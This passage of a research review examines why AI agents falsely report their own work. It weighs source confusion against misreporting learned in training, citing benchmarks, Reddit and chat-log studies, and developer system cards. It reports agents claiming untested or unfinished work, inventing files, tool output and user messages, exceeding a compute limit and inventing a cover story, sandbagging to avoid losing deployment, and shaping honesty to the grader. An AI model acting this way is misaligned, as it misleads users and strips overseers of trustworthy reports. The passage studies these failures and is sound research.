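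When Advani compared failed conversations, the judges' suspicion scores were 0.27 to 0.36 points lower if the agent had confidently claimed success than if it had admitted failure. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got the best score when Advani removed the closing message, but only 0.58 when the message was included. Giving the judges the exact task requirements helped little. On AppWorld, where there was no closing message, the judges seemed to treat a long series of calls as a sign of success, and none scored above 0.54. Using judges like these in training would reward agents for false reports.

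A much simpler classifier that used only word statistics reached 0.83 on tasks it had not seen. When Advani had each method flag the most suspicious tenth of conversations, the classifier caught 72% of the false successes and the best judge caught 13%. But half of the classifier's flags were false alarms, and it did much worse when transferred between airline and retail tasks.

Newer models are better judges, at least when they can check claims against the log. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026), GPT-6 Astra compared real coding agents' reports with their logs, one claim at a time, and caught 87% of the claims that the researchers had marked as unfaithful. It caught 60% when simply asked to find any unfaithful claims.

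### Tools that fail without saying so

An agent may also have to report on a tool call that returned nothing useful. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) isolated this situation with 1,024 questions about fictional internal records, such as a bank account balance. The model had to call a tool, which always returned an unusable result, and the study checked whether the model then reported the failure.

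Sethi and colleagues counted two kinds of answer as dishonest. In one, the model stated a value that the result could not support. In the other, it refused but gave a false reason, such as a policy against looking up balances. If $N_F$ and $N_U$ are the numbers of these answers among $N$ trials, the dishonest rate is

$$\text{DR} = \frac{N_F + N_U}{N}$$

The main model was Gemini 2.5 Flash. Its dishonest rate was 10% with a neutral prompt, 14% with a prompt telling it to base its answer on the tool's result, and 25% with the standard prompt of CrewAI, a popular framework for building agents. False excuses were rare. With the second prompt, nearly all the dishonest answers gave unsupported values.

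The rate depended almost entirely on whether the tool signalled the failure. With the second prompt, the model gave no dishonest answers when the tool returned a status of "error". When the tool returned "ok" with an unusable result, the rates were:

| Result marked "ok" | Dishonest answers |
|---|---|
| Value replaced by "[REDACTED]" | 45.3% |
| Value replaced by garbled text | 23.3% |
| Value out of date or unavailable | 18.6% |
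| Needed field missing | 14.0% |
| No data | 8.1% |
| Result cut off before the value | 3.5% |

The average for these six cases is about 19%. An agent counted as dishonest even if it invented nothing and only repeated the garbled text, as in "the current balance is #Zx!!", which few readers would believe. The high rate for redacted values may include many such harmless answers.

The unusable result was in the context window, usually just before the answer, so the model had not failed to retain it. The false reports also don't look like claims of success made regardless of the record, because the model was honest whenever the tool returned "error". Misreading the result is a better explanation for many of them. A model that reads missing data as zero has misunderstood something the tool really returned. But the design can't show whether the model mistook its own guess for the tool's answer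 or produced a number because the prompt called for one.

The dishonest rate fell from 14.1% to 0.9% when an added instruction required the model to write either "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED" before it answered. It fell only to 6.5% when the instruction told the model to verify the result but named no alternative to answering. Neszmélyi and Pfister similarly found that people falsely claimed far fewer of another agent's actions when "commanded" was one of the possible answers. In both cases, some false claims came from the lack of a suitable answer.

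*Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026) reports a similar effect across six models and 3,600 responses. After a tool failure, 22.8% of reports falsely claimed success. A general instruction to be transparent reduced this to 9.3%, and a fixed format with separate fields for status, evidence, limitations and next action reduced it to 0.8%. The format changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show which change reduced the false claims.

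### Obstructed tasks

Agents do not always report a failure, even when they receive a clear error message. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models from 2025 or earlier on 200 tasks that they could not complete as instructed. The researchers had broken or removed a tool, supplied an irrelevant file, or asked for a document that did not exist. When the file-reading tools returned errors, the models gave an answer without mentioning the failure in 62.5% of cases on average.

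In another task, the agent couldn't read the file it needed, but the same folder held a readable file with a similar name. On average, agents used the second file without saying so 54% of the time. The agent had to look for the second file after failing to open the first, which suggests that this wasn't a source error, although the answer alone could look like one because it attributes real information to the wrong document.

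The most serious cases involved downloads. When users asked for a document that did not exist online, agents wrote a file and passed it off as the requested document in 45% of cases. GPT-5 never did this, because it always marked such files as synthetic. Some agents then opened the file they had written and analysed it. The invented text now appeared in a block marked as a tool result, which was misleading about its origin. The agent could still have identified the true source, because its call to write the file was also in context.

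Guo and colleagues also published ten runs in detail. In these logs, the agent often printed a line such as "Dose found: None" and then gave a specific dose with a plausible explanation. The true record was in context and the agent had stated its central fact, so neither a lost record nor a simple misreading can explain these answers. They fit misreporting better than a source error, but the researchers picked the ten runs as examples, so the runs can't show how common the pattern is.

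Sethi and colleagues' model reported every signalled failure honestly, but Guo and colleagues' agents left many unreported. One difference was that many of Guo and colleagues' tasks required the agent to choose from a list or return only a value in a fixed format, which left little room to report a problem. When the researchers removed that requirement for three models, the rate of unreported failures fell from 87.5% to 47.5% for one, from 87.5% to 52.5% for another and from 95% to 72.5% for the third. Telling the agents not to guess and to report problems also lowered the rate, but 25% to 50% of failures still went unreported.

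The measure also counts responses that are not overclaims. An agent that picks option B from a list hides its failure to read the file, but does not claim to have read it. In this respect, it resembles a participant in the forced confabulation experiments who had to answer every question.

### Plans that differ from actions

Bu and colleagues built SPADE-Bench (2026) to look for deception by agents. According to Smyth and colleagues, it scores how far an agent's tool calls diverge from its declared plan, using simulated tools and tasks with added pressure.

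An agent that doesn't follow its plan hasn't necessarily made a false report. When it declares the plan, it hasn't yet done anything it could misremember, and it may later drop a step for a good reason. But a dropped step puts the agent in the same situation as the people in Sunderrajan's hiring experiments, who formed an intention and never carried it out. To test agents for the same error, researchers would have to check whether the final report lists the dropped step as done. A score that measures only how far the calls diverge from the plan can't show whether the agent confused the two, though both would normally be in its context.

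Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) checked agents' reports more directly in *AgentDecept*. They gave nine models 477 tasks in AppWorld's simulated apps and added pressure to each task, such as a conflicting order from an authority or a limit on queries. A judging model then compared each agent's statements with the record in chronological order. If a tool returned a result after turn $t$, the agent could know about it only from turn $t+1$, so the judge could not count a statement at turn $t$ as hiding it. This rule helps separate false reports from honest mistakes.

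The share of runs judged deceptive ranged from none of 472 for Claude Opus 5 to 24.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its query limit, deleted no emails and reported that it had deleted them all. This resembles the error in the hiring experiments. In another, GLM 5.3 FlashX wrote what looked like tool output in its own message, including return numbers, while the real calls were failing. If the agent later took that text for real output, it made a reality monitoring error, but only after inventing the output. Zhang and colleagues label what an agent reports, not what it intends, so their labels can't show whether the agents intended to deceive in such cases. They also found no consistent link between longer runs and more false reports, though one would expect such a link if agents were forgetting what they had done.

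Claude Opus 5's record on this benchmark contrasts with its 36 overclaims in 100 runs of OverclaimBench, possibly because a failed call leaves an error message in the context window, while an unopened file leaves nothing. Agents may be more likely to report a failure they have seen than an omission they would have to look for, much as readers in Bower, Black and Turner's study remembered obstacles in a story better than routine steps. But the two benchmarks differ in many other ways, and GPT-5.6 Sol gave false reports fairly often in both.

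### Errors in one direction

If agents simply confused what they had done with what they had planned, they should sometimes deny work they had done. Few benchmarks test for this. In *AgentSWE* (2026), where coding agents had to build or improve other agents, the record did not support nine of the final reports, and in all nine the agent claimed that the work was complete. In another 21 reports, the agent admitted partial completion or failure, and the record contradicted none of them.

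That pattern fits misreporting, but it doesn't rule out source confusion, which would also produce mostly false claims if combined with a strong readiness to say "done". None out of 21 is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 13%. One of the nine cases looks like a source error. GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program produced the required output, but the final file differed from every version it had run. It may have credited the final version with a result from an earlier one, as someone might mistake a memory of taking yesterday's pill for a memory of taking today's.

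A more direct test is to show the agent its record again just before it reports. Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram did this in *The Agent Knew* (2026), with agents that had taken an unauthorised action and then asked permission for it as if it had not yet happened. Seeing the record reduced the share of false reports only from 80% to 71%.

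## False reports of actions by deployed systems

Benchmark researchers can compare every report with a complete log, but people who use agents for real work seldom check the log. They tend to discover a false report when something it described doesn't work. Evidence from deployed systems therefore comes mostly from complaints, chat histories and developers' accounts of their own models.

### A model that claimed to have a laptop

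In April 2025 the research lab Transluce published tests of a pre-release version of o3, a model that OpenAI has since retired. Transluce collected more than 1,000 conversations, and in 71 of them the model claimed to have run code on a laptop. It had no laptop and, in these tests, no tool for running code. When users challenged such claims, it often defended them in detail. In one conversation, it gave the user a large number and claimed that a program had confirmed it was prime. After the user pointed out that the number was divisible by 3, the model blamed a copying mistake and said it no longer had the real prime.

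The 71 conversations show that a model can report an action it had no means of performing. They can't be used to estimate how often o3 made such claims in ordinary use, because Transluce was looking for false claims and pressing the model about them. Source confusion is an unlikely explanation, because presumably nothing in the conversations had mentioned a laptop. The idea of a laptop more likely came from training text, since people who write about running code usually run it on their own computers.

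Transluce suggested several causes. Training may have rewarded correct answers without checking how the model claimed to have reached them. The model had also learned to use tools, and may have kept writing as though it had them. And it could not see its reasoning from earlier turns, so when a user asked how it had got an answer, it had to explain without that record. The missing reasoning could account for the elaborate defences, but not for a false claim in a first reply, when the reasoning was still in the context window.

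A software fault later deleted another agent's reasoning. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a change to its coding agent on 26 March 2026 was meant to delete old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. Instead, the software deleted reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session, sometimes including reasoning from the task in progress. Until Anthropic fixed the fault on 10 April, the agent kept working "increasingly without memory of why" it was doing so. Users complained that it forgot things, repeated itself and made odd choices of tools.

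Anthropic does not list false claims of completion among the symptoms. Repetition is closer to the opposite error, forgetting a completed action. This is only weak evidence against the idea that losing reasoning causes overclaims, because the fault left tool calls and their results in place. Anthropic had also lowered the agent's default reasoning effort that month, which makes the complaints harder to interpret.

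OpenAI's system card for o3, which describes its safety tests, points to another possible factor. On questions about people, o3 gave correct answers 59% of the time and false ones 33% of the time, compared with 47% and 16% for the earlier model o1. If both figures are shares of all the questions, o3 answered 92 out of 100 and o1 only 63. Of the 29 extra answers, 12 were right and 17 were wrong. This would fit o3 needing less evidence before it answered, like a person with a lower criterion. But these questions were about facts, and OpenAI didn't test whether the same readiness to answer affected o3's claims about its own actions.

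### How often users complain

In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) searched 163,487 Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026 for complaints about how agents had carried out their work. A language model found 6,623 passages that described a failure and sorted them into 23 categories. In 679 passages, the agent had misstated what it did. Only three categories were larger: agents that kept running without making progress, ignored instructions, or departed from the expected course of work. One user found that an agent had never updated one of 15 files, although it said it had.

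How common this makes false reports depends on the denominator.

| Compared with | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Passages describing a failure | 6,623 | 10.3% |
| Posts describing a failure | 4,367 | At most 15.5% |
| All posts searched | 163,487 | At most 0.4% |

These figures don't measure what share of agents' reports are false. People post about failures they have noticed and think worth describing, and more than half of the posts came from two forums. In a check against human readers, the language model's labels were usually right, but it found only about two-thirds of the failures the readers identified. Mittal and colleagues used the posts to find out what kinds of failure exist, not to measure how common each kind is.

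They then surveyed 73 experienced users, whose memories also proved a poor guide. When asked to recall a time an agent had let them down, only 36 described a specific failure of the kind under study. Thirteen of the 16 people who read a scenario about excessive flattery or apology recognised it from experience, yet nobody in the survey had mentioned it unprompted. The number of participants who had experienced a failure was also unrelated to how often it appeared on Reddit. Participants rated false reports of actions as relatively serious and hard to notice, which suggests that many never lead to a complaint.

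### When developers object

Chat logs contain both the agent's claim and the developer's reply, so studying them doesn't depend on anyone's memory. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, analysed 20,574 sessions from 1,639 software projects. They counted an episode only if the developer corrected the agent or objected in the chat. Of the 16,118 episodes they found, 22.58%, or about 3,640, involved an agent misreporting the state of its own work. Some episodes had more than one label, and some sessions had more than one episode, so 22.58% is not the share of sessions with false reports.

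The share also depends on what developers notice. Let $r_i$ be the number of errors of kind $i$ and $v_i$ the proportion to which developers object in the chat. The share of episodes that each kind makes up is then

$$\text{share}_i = \frac{r_i v_i}{\sum_j r_j v_j}$$

Suppose agents make 100 false reports and 100 coding errors, and developers object to 20 of the false reports and 60 of the coding errors. False reports will make up only 25% of the episodes, although they were half of the errors. Developers can easily disprove a claim that a feature works by trying it, but a false claim to have read a file, like those in OverclaimBench, may never cause a visible problem.

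In one of Tang and colleagues' examples, a developer asked an agent to check whether a task was fully complete and working. The agent replied that it had reviewed everything, running tests where it could, and that all ten parts were in place. The developer then tried to add an internet address and got an error because a column was missing from the database. The claim that everything worked was false, but this doesn't show that the agent skipped its checks, which may have failed to cover this feature. Tang and colleagues' category therefore includes honest mistakes about results as well as overclaims about actions.

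The logs can be misleading because they may omit some of an agent's actions. A language model picked out 29,896 possible episodes, and a second pass rejected 13,778 of them. About 4,900 of the rejected episodes, more than a third, were claims that an agent had not done something that it might have done outside the chat log. A missing entry is good evidence of a missing action only if the software records every action.

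Tang and colleagues could not determine the cause of about 48% of the inaccurate self-reports. They attributed only 4.3% of all episodes, of every kind, to an agent losing earlier context. This is some evidence that lost context is not a common cause, but a language model assigned the causes, and its labels matched those of experts only 72% of the time.

False reports grew as a share of all episodes between February 2025 and April 2026. They may not have become more common, because the overall rate of episodes per user message fell. When Tang and colleagues analysed code-editor and command-line sessions separately, the increase was not statistically significant in either. False reports made up a larger share of episodes in command-line sessions (26.66%) than in code-editor sessions (20.36%), and command-line sessions were more common in later months, so the changing mix of sessions may explain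 part of the rise.

### Anthropic's accounts of its own models

Developers can examine their own staff's sessions in more detail than outsiders can. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) describes five failures from internal use. In one, the model said it had tested its work end to end when it had not. In another, it reported that newly released software was healthy without checking enough. It also concluded from a test it never ran that it had found a security issue. A model can therefore overclaim when reporting problems as well as successes.

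*Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), a commentary on the card, reports that this part of the card draws on 886 sessions and that some of the skipped checks would have taken almost no effort. The five failures can't show how common such failures are, because Anthropic chose them to illustrate how the model falls short of human researchers. They do show that a very capable model still makes false claims of testing, even when its users know it well.

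Newer models may make such claims much less often. Digital Applied (2026) reports that in an Anthropic test, 4.6% of the new model's summaries of its coding work were dishonest, compared with 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Users were still working with Sonnet 4.6 that spring, so figures for one model may not apply to the next. Results can also differ between tests. In OverclaimBench, Fable 5 still claimed to have done complete reviews after leaving files unopened.

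Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that by September, the next version was less likely than previous models to claim falsely that it had completed a task. But it was also more willing than recent Claude models to assert something it knew to be false when a developer instructed it to and it judged the harm to be small. A model can therefore get better at reporting its work without becoming more honest in general, which suggests that the two have at least partly different causes.

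### Looking for signs of intent

In another of the five failures in the June card, Claude tried to claim that its code came from a human, to avoid a second review. Anthropic describes this as a way around a check, which makes it misreporting, although it resembles a source error.

OpenAI's system card for o3 describes a test by the safety organisation Apollo Research in which an agent had 100 credits of computing time and instructions not to change the limit. The agent raised the limit to 500. When an administrator asked about the unusual use, it said it had stayed within the original limit and invented another explanation for its success. People may also deny actions they have forgotten, but this denial hid a breach of instructions, and forgetting would not explain the invented cover story. Apollo had strongly encouraged the model to pursue its goal, so the test shows that the model could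 behave this way but does not measure how often it would.

Such clear signs seem to be rare in less controlled settings. AI Digest's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes AI Village, a long-running project in which agents work on their own computers. Over dozens to hundreds of hours with each of 16 models, the project's staff saw many self-serving falsehoods, but never saw an agent state in its reasoning that it meant to lie and then do so. This is some evidence against frequent deliberate lying, although a model could lie deliberately without writing down its intention. Learned misreporting requires no plan to deceive, so the finding is not evidence against it.

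### An agent that took its own message for the user's

Some false reports are about what the user did. In *The worst bug I've seen so far in Claude Code*, the programmer Gareth Dwyer (2026) describes a January session in which Dwyer asked Claude Code to preview a draft article and list its five worst errors. It found five, then wrote, "Those are all intentional actually, leave them as is. Please deploy." It acted on this message as if Dwyer had sent it, and published the draft with its errors. When Dwyer asked about this, it replied, "Ha, no that was your message!"

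In the second session, Claude Code failed to finish a search for cheap flights and asked whether to run the missing routes again. It then wrote the user's reply itself, saying that the results were enough and that "I", meaning Dwyer, would check the remaining routes by hand.

In *Claude mixes up who said what*, Dwyer (April 2026) blamed the software around the model for labelling the model's internal text as a message from the user. If so, the model read its context window correctly when it firmly attributed the message to Dwyer, and its answer was false because the label was false. The model would then resemble a student who accepted a witness's false account of a key press more than a person with a faulty memory.

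Alternatively, the model may have written a user's message within its own turn and then lost track of who had written it, which would be a reality monitoring error. This would also fit Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell's finding that style affects how models represent a passage's author more than labels do, since a message like "That's enough, thanks!" is in the style of a user.

Dwyer blamed the software mainly because the model was confident that the user had sent the message. This is weak evidence, since o3 also confidently defended its invented laptop. In an update, Dwyer reported that readers doubted the explanation because they had seen similar errors with other models and interfaces. The errors seemed to occur more often as a conversation approached the limit of the context window. That pattern is easier to explain if the model causes the errors, though long sessions also give the software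 more chances to fail.

One user saw Claude write "Tear down the H100 too" (an H100 is an expensive AI chip) and then attribute the instruction to the user. In another session, Claude asked "Shall I commit this progress?" and treated its own question as the user's approval. These errors attract attention because they lead to unwanted actions, so a user may never notice when an agent invents an instruction that happens to match what they wanted.

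In a post on the forum LessWrong, Edward James Young describes a similar case that points more directly to the model as the cause. While Claude Code was monitoring training runs on its own, it sometimes wrote itself a message that began with a marker for a human's turn. It then followed the message's instructions, including some to change how it monitored the runs. The model seems to have imitated the format of a conversation and then treated its own text as real input.

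Both explanations can be true at once. A user of Cursor, another coding tool, posted a report on its forum titled *Agent appears to inject fake user_query / Human transcript and treat it as my input*, and a reply confirmed two faults. The software sometimes sent the model an instruction to continue an interrupted answer when the answer was already complete. The model also repeated the hidden markers that surround a user's message, and the software did not neutralise them, so the model's text could look like a real user message.

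A saved log may not show which explanation is right in a given case. In one project's Claude Code history, sg4tech found that 86.7% of the entries labelled "user" were probably not typed by a person. Most of this is by design, because Claude Code stores tool results and some automatic instructions under the same label. An investigator would need to know which part of the system produced each entry, and can't tell from the "user" label alone.

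In July 2026 Anthropic changed Claude Code so that notifications from background tasks state explicitly that no human input has occurred. This was meant to stop the agent from acting on approvals it had fabricated in the transcript. The notifications now give the agent information about the source when it might otherwise supply its own, but the change doesn't establish what went wrong in Dwyer's sessions.

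The same release fixed a fault that left background agents marked "failed" or "completed" after someone resumed them. A user can therefore see a false notice of completion even when the model has reported nothing. The release also added a rule that blocks tampering with Claude Code's transcript files. Anyone who checks an agent's report against those files has to be sure the agent hasn't changed them.

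## Predictions from human memory and the rival explanation of learned misreporting

If agents' false reports come from confusion about sources, agents should make them more often under the conditions that confuse people. The human experiments suggest eight predictions. Few of the agent studies were designed to test them, so most of the verdicts below rest on indirect evidence. "Supported" means only that agents err as predicted, not that source confusion is the cause, because learned misreporting may predict the same error.

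### Eight predictions

| Prediction | Human basis | Evidence from agents | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overclaims rise when the text of a plan resembles the record of the act | People confuse intending with acting more when the two involve similar movements | Nobody has varied the resemblance | Untested |
| Agents report skipped routine steps more often than skipped unusual ones | Readers remember script steps that a story left out | Models restated a faulty proof step in its usual, correct form | Untested |
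| Delay and load increase overclaims | Both make people worse at judging sources | Longer runs did not bring more false reports, though one heavy user saw more late in long sessions | Mostly contradicted with the record in context, untested after compaction |
| Required answers lead to invention | People who must answer later remember some of their inventions as real | Fixed answer formats hid failures, and a way to report failure reduced false answers | Supported |
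| Retelling hardens errors | People who repeated a false admission came to report the act as real | False notes misled later attempts, but agents often drop a claim when asked about it | Supported for stored notes only |
| Agents claim delegated work as their own | People claim actions they only watched or commanded | Delegation hid more gaps, but agents may have trusted false reports from subagents | Untested |
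| Confidence is a poor guide to accuracy | People confidently explain choices they never made | Models' confidence ratings barely differed between right and wrong source judgments | Supported |
| Recording acts helps more than recording plans | Notes on enacted decisions worked best in the hiring experiments | Nobody has compared the two | Untested |

The prediction about resemblance is central to the source monitoring framework, and it would be easy to test. Researchers could have agents write their plans either as loose prose or in the same format as tool calls, then count how many steps each group reports as done but never carried out.

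A test of the prediction about routine steps would have to account for how often agents skip each kind of step. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), Ryan Greenblatt reports that when he used Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on difficult research and software tasks, they were most likely to skip the trickier parts. Suppose an agent skips 10 of 100 routine steps and 40 of 100 unusual ones, then claims to have done 8 of the skipped routine steps and 20 of the skipped unusual ones. The prediction is true of this agent, because it falsely claims 80% of the routine steps it skipped and 50% of the unusual ones, but a simple count of false claims would make the prediction look wrong.

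Delay could affect source memory in two ways. University of Bristol's *The suggestibility effect* contrasts the source monitoring view with the idea that memory for a source fades. In the source monitoring view, errors depend on how distinctive the sources are when a person judges them. Text in a context window doesn't fade, so only the source monitoring view could apply while an agent's record is intact.

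Greenblatt found that agents more often claimed to have finished incomplete work when they were late in a session. Opus 4.5 tended to do so near the end of its 200,000-token context window, and Opus 4.6 around 500,000 to 700,000 tokens into its million-token window. This looks like an effect of load, but the information was still available to the agent, which typically said at once that it had not finished when Greenblatt asked, "did you complete the full instructions?" Greenblatt suggests instead that training may have rewarded finishing early, for example by penalising long attempts or cutting them off when they outgrew the context window.

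Some of the human evidence on retelling concerns repetition by other people. In *Experimental and meta-analytic evidence that source variability of misinformation does not increase eyewitness suggestibility*, people recognised details less accurately after encountering misinformation three times than after encountering it once. It made no difference whether one witness or three had supplied it. Agents' write-ups can mislead other agents in a similar way. Greenblatt found that the write-ups sometimes convinced reviewing agents that a task had succeeded, occasionally even when the reviewer had been told to look for the exact kind of cheating involved. The false claim then persists because the next agent treats it as evidence, even if the first agent never came to believe it.

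False reports about delegated work are hard to interpret for a related reason. People in the observation experiments took credit for things someone else had really done, whereas an agent that repeats a subagent's false claim reports something nobody did. Smyth and colleagues quote Anthropic as acknowledging that Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". To test whether agents make the same error as people, researchers would need to ask an agent which of several completed steps it had done itself and which its subagents had done.

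The predictions about required answers and confidence have the best support, but they don't distinguish between the two explanations, because training that rewards complete, confident reports would also lead agents to fill in missing answers and sound sure of them. Greenblatt almost never saw an agent volunteer that it might have done a poor job.

### How training could produce false reports

Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader may be a program, a person or another model. Suppose an agent has left part of a task undone. A report of complete success earns 1 point if the grader misses the gap and nothing if the grader finds it, while an honest admission earns $a$ points. If the grader finds the gap with probability $q$, the false report earns more on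 average when

$$1 - q > a$$

If an admission earns 0.3 points, training favours false reports unless the grader catches at least 70% of them. As long as the model sometimes produces each kind of report, training will strengthen whichever kind scores better.

Greenblatt calls the resulting behaviour "apparent-success-seeking" and blames it mainly on poor grading of tasks that are hard to check. In one example, Opus 4.5 had to convert a program to a different way of handling simultaneous tasks. It added new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests still passed because the code they tested hadn't changed. The agent described this as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When asked directly whether it had converted the program, it said it had not.

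The essay is one person's account of unusually hard and autonomous work, mostly with two models that are no longer current. Greenblatt thought it about 70% likely that the behaviour would be greatly reduced within a year on tasks of comparable difficulty. OverclaimBench found the same pattern in newer models, so it is not limited to one user's experience, but neither source includes observations of the behaviour developing during training.

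Halstead and Westover made an earlier version of the argument about OpenAI's reasoning models. In one stage of their training, the grader scored a model's answer without seeing its reasoning, so it often couldn't check whether the model had followed the method it claimed. Halstead and Westover asked models to work through every step of a program that finds the prime factors of 6,340,427, and then say whether they had skipped any. The number is 1,861 × 3,407, but some versions of the prompt included a hint that it was prime.

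They compared o1 with o1-preview, which had not gone through that stage. Over five versions of the prompt, o1-preview falsely claimed to have followed the program in 61 of 151 attempts and admitted in 60 that it had not. o1 made the false claim in 123 of 150 attempts and the admission in 3. The other attempts made neither statement or failed for technical reasons. The argument predicts this difference, though the two models may also have differed in other parts of their training.

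A more specific prediction fit the results less well. Lying about the method should benefit a model most when it is confident of the answer, so a hint that the number is prime should encourage lying. As predicted, removing the hint made o3-mini more honest. But in the two versions that differed only in the hint, removing it raised false claims from 12 to 15 of 30 for o1-preview and from 26 to 30 of 30 for o1.

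The best experimental evidence comes from *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), which defines reward-seeking as how far a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader prefers. Trying to please the grader and trying to do what the developers intend lead to the same behaviour when the grader and developers agree. The researchers therefore trained two copies of a model to believe that they disagree, using thousands of invented documents such as news articles and company memos. One copy was taught that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leaders want honesty, and the other was taught the reverse.

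Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool on a coding task that it could complete only by using that tool. The researchers tested an early and a late version of o3 from a training run without safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
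| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty therefore depended much more on what it believed the grader wanted. The researchers found the same pattern in a task where the model could falsify regulatory reports. They also tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests. When the grader and another authority, such as users, preferred different coding styles, the grader's preference shifted the original gpt-oss-120b's style by an average of 33 percentage points and the cheating version's by 86.

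These results show that reinforcement learning can make a model's honesty depend on its grader, but they don't show that this causes overclaims in released agents. The models were unfinished, and breaking a promise is different from misreporting one's work. The documents also mainly made the late model more honest. When it believed the grader wanted completion, it broke its promise about as often as it had before reading any documents.

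According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5 system card attributes o3's false claims about its actions to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI responded by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure, which raises $a$ in the inequality above.

That training seems to have helped with similar tasks. GPT-5 never presented an invented file as a missing document, and Guo and colleagues think OpenAI's measures against deception probably explain this. But in another of their tasks, GPT-5 left 62.5% of failures unreported, compared with 27.5% for the older GPT-4.1. On OverclaimBench, the later GPT-5.6 models claimed a complete review in 48.4% of their incomplete runs. They either made that claim or didn't mention the gap in 93.6% of those runs.

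One possible reason is that the OverclaimBench tasks were long but possible. A model that has learned to admit failure when a task is impossible may not have learned to admit that it stopped early. Rewarding admissions on ordinary tasks is harder because if $a$ is too high, a model can earn nearly as much by giving up as by finishing.

Smyth and colleagues suggest a second way training could go wrong, even if graders were never fooled. If the training tasks were easy enough that models always did the work they reported, a model that had learned to report what it did would behave the same in training as one that had just learned to end with a report of success. The two would differ only when users gave them work long or tedious enough to skip. On this account, the false report is a habit carried over from tasks where such reports were true, which makes it quite similar to a script.

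### Where the explanations conflict

Learned misreporting predicts that false reports will favour the agent and will persist even when the agent can see the record of what it did. Agents on OverclaimBench still overclaimed with the record of what they had read in their context window. Showing other agents their record again just before they reported made little difference. Both results are hard to explain by lost or confused memories.

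In the tool-failure experiments, however, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave dishonest answers almost only when a tool returned "ok" with an unusable result. This suggests that many false reports occur because nothing in the context clearly marks the failure.

Learned misreporting can explain this too. A grader can easily check a report against an error message, so training would have punished models for hiding errors while rewarding them for hiding gaps that graders couldn't see. An error message also doesn't always prevent a false report. Greenblatt had an agent set up new machines with an existing script. The script printed errors showing that it had failed, but the agent said the job was done. When Greenblatt later found the problem and asked about it, the agent knew that the script had failed.

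Both explanations could be true of the same report. Suppose training has made an agent report a step as complete unless something in its context counts strongly against it. An error message is usually strong enough evidence, but a file the agent never opened produces no such message. In signal detection terms, training sets the criterion and the record in the agent's context supplies the evidence. Such an agent would overclaim on OverclaimBench but report most signalled tool failures honestly. It would also admit a gap when asked, because the question would prompt it to compare its calls with the task, which it had not done before.

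Greenblatt similarly combines the two explanations. He attributes the behaviour to training but suspects that "subconscious" drives, motivated reasoning and confabulation produce it without a deliberate plan. When questioned, one agent agreed that it had been looking for an excuse to stop. Greenblatt gives this admission little weight because the model probably has no better access to its reasons than another model reading the same log. Nisbett and Wilson made much the same point about people.

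Researchers have had trouble separating confusion from deception in other settings. In one test, o3 sometimes did badly at arithmetic on purpose after reading that if it scored high, its developers would not deploy it and would erase its knowledge of arithmetic. Some researchers thought the model might have taken this as a hint that the user wanted a low score. When they made the user's wishes clearer, without telling the model to do its best, the deliberate errors disappeared.

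Researchers who had worked on the original test replied that the model underperformed when a high score threatened its deployment or its knowledge, even with some prompts that didn't mention deployment. It didn't underperform when the consequences were unrelated. They also warned that someone who tries enough changes to a test can nearly always find one that makes bad behaviour disappear. Their critics answered that they had chosen their own changes in advance, and only to remove confusion. Both sides accepted that some confusion was possible, but disagreed about whether it could explain the whole pattern.

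A similar doubt applies to the prime-number test. Halstead and Westover acknowledge that a request to check about 2,500 possible factors by hand may be so absurd that a model treats it as an invitation to pretend. They expected more capable models to lie less if confusion was the cause, and more if training rewarded lying. On OverclaimBench, more capable models were about as likely as less capable ones from the same company to mislead readers about an incomplete review, so the result supports neither explanation.

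### An experiment that could separate them

No published experiment varies both an agent's access to its record and whether a false report would make the agent look better. The following design would vary both, using the method of the hiring experiments.

An agent receives a software job and writes a plan of 40 small steps, such as converting a file or checking a setting. The software lets it carry out 20 of them, chosen at random, and then ends the work. The agent is also told to describe in its notes what would probably happen if it carried out another 20 steps, without carrying them out. A further 20 steps appear only in the final questions. This gives equal numbers of steps that the agent performed, only planned, only imagined and never mentioned.

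The agent then receives a notice about the steps, which have been split at random into two groups. According to the notice, any agent that performed a step in the first group met one of the user's requirements, and any agent that performed a step in the second damaged the user's backup. These outcomes are invented, and the real steps are harmless. Because the notice arrives after the work, whether a step is creditable or embarrassing can't affect how the agent carried it out or recorded it. The notice also doesn't identify the steps this agent performed, so it gives the agent no reason to guess that it performed a creditable one.

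The researchers next make three versions of the session. The first keeps the full execution record. The second keeps the plan and notes but omits the tool calls and their results. The third keeps the full record and adds a "not run" line for each undone step. The agent writes an ordinary final report in each version. In fresh copies without that report, it then answers a question about each step, choosing from "performed", "only planned", "only imagined" and "never mentioned". Using fresh copies prevents the agent from basing its answers on the report it just wrote.

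Let $H$ be the rate at which the agent answers "performed" for steps it performed, and $F$ the rate for steps it only planned. The table uses invented values to illustrate the results expected under each explanation.

| Explanation | Record | Steps | $H$ | $F$ | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
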